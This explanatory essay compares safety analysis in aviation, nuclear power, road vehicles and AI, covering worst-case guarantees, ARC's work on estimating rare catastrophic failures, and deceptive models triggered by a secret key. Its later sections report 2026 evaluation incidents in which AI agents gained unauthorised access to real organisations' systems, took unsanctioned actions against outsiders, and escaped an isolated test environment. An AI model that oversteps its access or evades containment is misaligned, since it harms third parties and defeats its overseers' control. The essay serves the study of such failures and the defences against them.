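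A broader UN regulation, for automated driving systems in general, was scheduled for a vote in June 2026. Its drafts would cover city streets and require the manufacturer to present a safety case, with a competent and careful human driver as the safety benchmark. In the van scene, whether the collision counts as preventable depends on how early the assessment of that driver begins. At 50 km/h, even an excellent driver might be unable to avoid a pedestrian who appears 15 m ahead, but a careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the van and avoided the collision.

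### Numbers, judgement and responsibility

Each industry uses both numbers and judgement, but for different decisions.

| | Where there is a number | Where judgement decides | Who has to justify leaving a state out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | combinations of failures, and some weather | whether a single failure is foreseeable | the manufacturer, to the regulator |
| Nuclear power | frequencies in some national rules | whether confidence is high enough for practical elimination | the plant's operator and designers, to the national regulator |
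| Road vehicles | exposure classes, and some UN test conditions | what other road users might foreseeably do | the manufacturer, partly to an approval authority |

The same numerical limit can also allow very different amounts of harm. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Aviation's original allowance for all catastrophic system failures was also one per 10 million hours, which for Lloyd and Tye's 100 aircraft meant one accident in about 33 years. At that rate, a million automated cars, each driving 400 hours a year, would cause up to 40 deaths a year. They might still be much safer than human drivers, but the deaths would be too frequent to describe as "virtually never".

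Responsibility for an accident doesn't always depend on whether people could have foreseen it. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage even if it was not at fault, unless an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the damage. The government did not apply this exception to TEPCO after the tsunami. The company has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, even though the courts found that its executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty.

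The driver of a road vehicle usually remains responsible when a system only assists. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company answerable to the regulator for how the car drives. If such a car hits the pedestrian behind the van, that company may have to explain why it assumed that nobody would step out faster than 5 km/h.

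## When an attacker or an AI agent can choose the state

Unlike storms, worn parts or earthquakes, a person who wants to cause an accident looks for the weak point in a design. How often a state occurred when nobody was trying to cause it is a poor guide to how often it will occur once someone is.

Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* (2017), another chapter of his textbook, gives an example from building wiring. A residual-current device cuts off the electricity when current leaks. Suppose a certain device malfunctions once a year when nobody tampers with it, and the safety analysis relies on that figure. An intruder who can reprogram the device can make it malfunction every day, each time after somebody has reset it. The hazard then occurs 365 times as often as the analysis assumed.

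The 3/*n* bound fails here too, because it holds only if future inputs resemble past ones, and an attacker deliberately picks unusual ones.

### Reachable, rare and findable

A state that someone might choose can have three properties that are easy to confuse. It is reachable if some permitted sequence of changes leads to it. It is rare under random sampling if ordinary use seldom produces it. It is findable if somebody could reach it by searching with the time and computing power they have.

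Some rare states are reachable, but an attacker has no practical way to find them. For example, nothing prevents an attacker from typing in the random 128-bit key that protects an encrypted message, but there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A billion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about five billion years on average to find the right one.

This depends on the attacker learning nothing from a wrong guess except that it is wrong. Suppose a badly designed lock also displays how many of the 128 bits are correct. The attacker can enter any key, then flip one bit at a time and watch whether the count goes up or down. This finds the right key in about 130 attempts, even though a random guess is no more likely to be right than before.

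AI models often behave more like the bad lock. A small change to an input usually changes the output slightly, so a searcher can tell whether they are getting closer to a failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that attackers can often make image classifiers mislabel a picture however they like, and that people often get around the restrictions on AI systems shortly after release, despite the developers' efforts.

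| State | Reachable | Rare at random | Findable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right 128-bit key, if wrong guesses reveal nothing | yes | yes | no |
| The same key, if the lock counts correct bits | yes | yes | yes |
| An input that makes an AI model fail badly | usually | yes | often |
| A severe storm on an air route | yes | yes | yes, with weather radar |

The table includes the storm because a pilot who wanted to fly into one could find one. Aviation safety analysts can treat flying into a storm as a chance event because nearly every crew uses its radar to avoid storms.

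How hard a state is to find also depends on who is searching. Someone who has seen a key written down can use it at once, even if it would take a stranger billions of years to guess. Anyone who claims that nobody can find a state therefore has to specify what the searcher knows.

### Ladkin's levels of security risk

Ladkin thinks that probability is the wrong tool for deliberate harm. His chapter defines a vulnerability as a mechanism by which software can enter a state that causes harm. An exploit is a means of making it do so, and a vector is a means of getting the exploit into the system. He then distinguishes five levels:

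1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows about it, but nobody has an exploit.
3. An exploit exists.
4. A vector exists as well.
5. The exploit is installed and only has to run.

As long as nobody has an exploit, the chance of harm is the chance that the system enters the bad state by itself, which Ladkin calls the "in the wild" chance. Once somebody has one, the chance of harm depends on who wants to use it and whether they can get access. Ladkin asks how likely it is that such a person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. He thinks no engineering concept can answer this, and that the answer can change from day to day while the system stays the same.

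Ladkin therefore replaces likelihood with the level a vulnerability has reached. An analyst combines this with the severity of the hazard and whether the exploit runs automatically or needs a person to trigger it. He calls the result "possibilistic", following Lee Clarke's book *Worst Cases*.

Levels 4 and 5 matter only if the attacker has to change the system from inside. If an attack only uses a service the system offers to everyone, level 3 is the highest that matters. This seems to be the case for an AI model that answers questions from the public, since anyone with an input that makes the model fail can type it in.

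The scheme is useful for deciding what to block, because each level is a barrier that engineers can try to keep in place. But it still depends on social factors, such as whether anybody knows about a vulnerability. If an attacker keeps a discovery secret, the defenders will go on believing that they are at level 1. The levels also do not help much in deciding which of two systems to protect first when both have the same level and severity. If attackers target one every day and have never shown interest in the other, an organisation with a limited budget should probably start with the one being attacked. Attack records can support that decision, though they go out of date quickly.

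### Average performance and worst-case guarantees

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its average performance on test data. If input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) and causes a loss *L*(*x*), the average loss is the sum of *p*(*x*)*L*(*x*) over all inputs. Under a worst-case guarantee, *L*(*x*) stays below some limit for every reachable *x*. The guarantee doesn't depend on *p*(*x*), so it still holds if an attacker chooses the input.

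A model that fails on one input in a million has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 random test inputs without a failure. But a user who finds one failing input and keeps sending it gets a failure every time.

AI safety researchers have debated since at least 2018 whether to aim for worst-case guarantees. Supporters argue that a powerful system might cause irreversible damage quickly, so it must avoid catastrophe even on inputs that are improbable or unlike its training data. The model may still make ordinary mistakes, but it must never apply its abilities to something actively harmful. Only failures that a competent overseer would recognise as catastrophic count against it.

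Researchers have proposed three main ways to guard against inputs that make a model behave catastrophically. In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for such inputs, and the developers train the model on the ones found. In verification, they try to prove that no such input exists. In transparency research, they inspect the model's internal workings for signs of how it might fail.

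Testing, verification and transparency all have gaps. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a tester finds 23 failures in a year, while users with a thousand times as much computing power find 33, including ten that the tester never saw. Verification needs a formal definition of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to write. Transparency might reveal some kinds of failure and miss others, so developers who keep correcting the failures they see may end up with a model whose remaining failures are hidden from them.

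One hopeful argument is that the abilities a model needs for deliberate harm must come from training. If some part of the model is never active on the training data, training cannot have made that part competent. Inspectors could then look for the dangerous mechanism while the model handles ordinary inputs, without finding the rare input that sets it off. This is plausible, but inspectors may not understand what they see, even if they know where to look.

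### When worst-case assumptions make sense

Sceptics reply that worst-case assumptions are often far-fetched and make problems impossible to solve. The strength of that reply depends on why someone made the assumption.

The strongest reason to consider unlikely states is that an opponent, whether an attacker or the model itself, may be looking for gaps in the safeguards. In that case it does not help that only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, because the opponent is looking for those actions.

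This differs from a situation where most options are bad but nobody is picking the worst one. Suppose half the models a training process might produce are dangerous. The process does not select for dangerous models, so the chance of getting one is a half. That probability is alarming, but better training could lower it.

Cryptographers have another reason to assume the worst. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. It therefore doesn't matter that eavesdroppers are rare. Leveson and Thomas's "worst-case environmental conditions" seem to work in a similar way, as does the game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the wind, since a controller that copes with the worst wind copes with all the others.

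Worst-case thinking can also account for many small risks together. If a hundred independent disaster scenarios each have a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%, so the fact that each is far-fetched is a poor reason to ignore them all. Some people also assume the worst to correct for people's habit of planning optimistically, or because they think their work matters most if a problem turns out to be harder than expected.

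The measured frequency of a state is nearly irrelevant only when an opponent can choose that state. In other cases, an analyst who assumes the worst should be open to evidence that it is very improbable.

### Estimating a failure without finding it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability that a model would behave catastrophically without having to find an input on which it does. This would avoid the limits of searching for such inputs.

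*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an imaginary engineering assistant, a model *M* that takes a project description *x* and suggests an action *M*(*x*). A catastrophe detector *C* outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* comes from a stated distribution *D*.

If this probability is one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸), random testing is hopeless because it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe once. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowledge of the model's structure could help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

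The estimate relies heavily on the three conditions being independent, as with the two instruments that shared a power supply. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants methods that can detect such dependence inside a network.

The Alignment Research Center's early method went through the network one layer at a time, replacing the exact distribution of activity in each layer with a simpler one. This loses information. In the center's example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on the answer. The next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't track where the first answer came from treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

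One purpose of the research is to detect a model that behaves well in training while intending harm later. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use and reveal its intent by acting harmfully. This could happen too rarely for testers to observe, but a good estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still be higher than for a harmless model. The estimate would not need to be exact, because ARC expects the difference to be large.

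The approach assumes that the detector has some chance of recognising each kind of catastrophe. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model as the detector and give it more time to think, but a much more capable model might find catastrophic actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognising. The approach also assumes that it is possible to build a useful model that hardly ever sets the detector off.

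The choice of *D* matters most when someone can choose the state. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when it receives a particular 128-bit key. If *D* makes every key equally likely, the correct estimate of the probability of catastrophe is about 3 in 10³⁹, but an attacker who has the key can cause the catastrophe with certainty.

ARC's partial answer is to search over distributions. One process adjusts *D* to make catastrophe more likely, while another trains the model to make it less likely. Even if *D* gives catastrophic inputs a probability of one in a trillion, an accurate estimate would show whether a small change to *D* raised that probability, so the search could make progress before finding a single failure. This would help find many rare inputs but not the key, because nothing indicates how to adjust *D* towards it. ARC concedes that its methods would miss a deceptive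 model that behaves well until it receives an input the testers could not produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. It hopes eventually to give the estimator any information the model has about future inputs.

### Results on random networks

When ARC described this approach, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which tests more often where failures are likely. Methods that look inside the model did beat naive random sampling, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the research.

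In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than its list of parameters, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC has not proved this in general. By the end of that year it had an algorithm for one simple geometric problem, believed it had one for networks with random weights, and had made partial progress on a small network with one trained layer.

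The work on random weights led to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. Its width is the number of units in a layer. The paper's algorithm starts with a summary of the input distribution (its averages, the correlations between inputs, and some measures of how far it departs from a bell curve) and calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network.

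They prove that their best algorithm can match sampling's error with less computation, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions between the layers, and a small enough permitted error. In experiments at width 256, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

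They also tested the algorithm on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 random samples, its error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. It beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. If 5,695 random samples had produced no event, the 3/*n* bound could only have put the rate below about one in 1,900.

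This is a considerable improvement, but the networks had random weights. Training selects weights roughly as an attacker selects inputs, so a result about typical weights may not hold for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks built by an adversary as open problems, and think both would require information about how the weights were chosen. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's plain-language account of the paper, describes work on trained networks as the next step. Until that work succeeds, the method can't provide a failure probability for any AI system in use.

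### Agents add to the list of permitted changes

An airliner's flight does not cause storms, so an analyst can list the possible weather conditions before considering what the crew will do. This order does not work for an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by running programs and using other tools. An agent can create files, open accounts and send messages, and each of these actions may make new changes possible.

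The search procedure still works in principle if the analyst includes the agent's actions among the permitted changes. But the list of permitted changes then depends on what the agent can do, which is often what the test is meant to find out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) observes that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what those models can do.

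One missing entry can also make many states look unreachable. Leaving eruptions out of the crude model of an airway hid only one state, volcanic ash. But if an analyst wrongly assumes that a test computer has no internet connection, every system on the internet looks unreachable.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this mistake. It had been testing the models' hacking abilities on simulated networks, some of them provided by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic assumed that the models had no internet access and told them so in their instructions, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of live data.

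Anthropic found these breaches in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate is of little use for predicting the next test, because four of the six runs used the same scenario and a breach was possible only where the connection was open. The earliest breaches dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Before the review, the record therefore showed no breaches, and the 3/*n* bound would have put the rate at no more than one in 47,000, half the rate that the review found.

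The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a different mistake in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It assumed that agents would use the internet to download tools for the exercise. It also thought that models with safety training didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone.

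In 10 of the 122 runs, about 8%, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm. Some agents also found material that earlier agents had left online, so earlier runs had added states to the environment of later ones.

The 8% figure is an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

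| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The runs were not independent either, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the runs do show that an agent with an open connection can reach these states, and one run would have been enough to show this.

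### Limits on access

Requiring a safety case to cover every reachable state might seem to rule out deploying any agent. An agent with an open internet connection could plausibly affect almost anything online, so the rule would forbid every use of it. Similarly, the reachable-state variation makes both flying and parking hazards.

The best reply is that developers can change which states are reachable. Ladkin's example is a computer with no connection to other systems (an air gap), strictly controlled access, and no way to bring in outside data. If exploiting a vulnerability requires installing something on that computer, the vulnerability stays harmless however many people know about it.

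The difference between an unlikely state and an unreachable one matters more when an attacker or AI agent is searching for that state than when it can arise only by chance. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to contact an outside system. That is good protection against a single accidental attempt. But if an agent keeps trying different routes, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. If there is no connection to the outside system, repeated attempts don't improve the agent's chances.

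Anthropic says that testing models without their usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Containment limits which states are reachable, and an engineer can check it without knowing anything about the model. Most such safeguards instead make harmful states less likely, and they may have failures that a persistent search could find. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits, which seems right to me as a design rule even for models that usually do.

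But a barrier makes a state unreachable only if the barrier exists. Anthropic believed that its tests had no internet connection, but they did. The company now says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. A real barrier can also have a flaw. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Ladkin's scheme, that flaw was presumably at level 1 until the models found it. Developers therefore still need to monitor what agents do behind a barrier and estimate how likely the barrier is to fail.

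Barriers can also make a test less informative. AISI wanted internet access because a test without it would understate what a capable attacker could do. It now plans to control connections more finely, watch tests as they run, and require a specific justification for any internet access. Finer control could preserve much of the benefit of access. For example, an agent that downloads software may need to read from a site like GitHub, where some of the unsanctioned actions took place, but it doesn't need permission to post there.

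The objection still partly holds for agents whose job is to deal with strangers. An agent that answers a company's email has to be able to write to people outside the company, so no barrier can make every harmful message unreachable. Its developers can still block its access to the payroll system.
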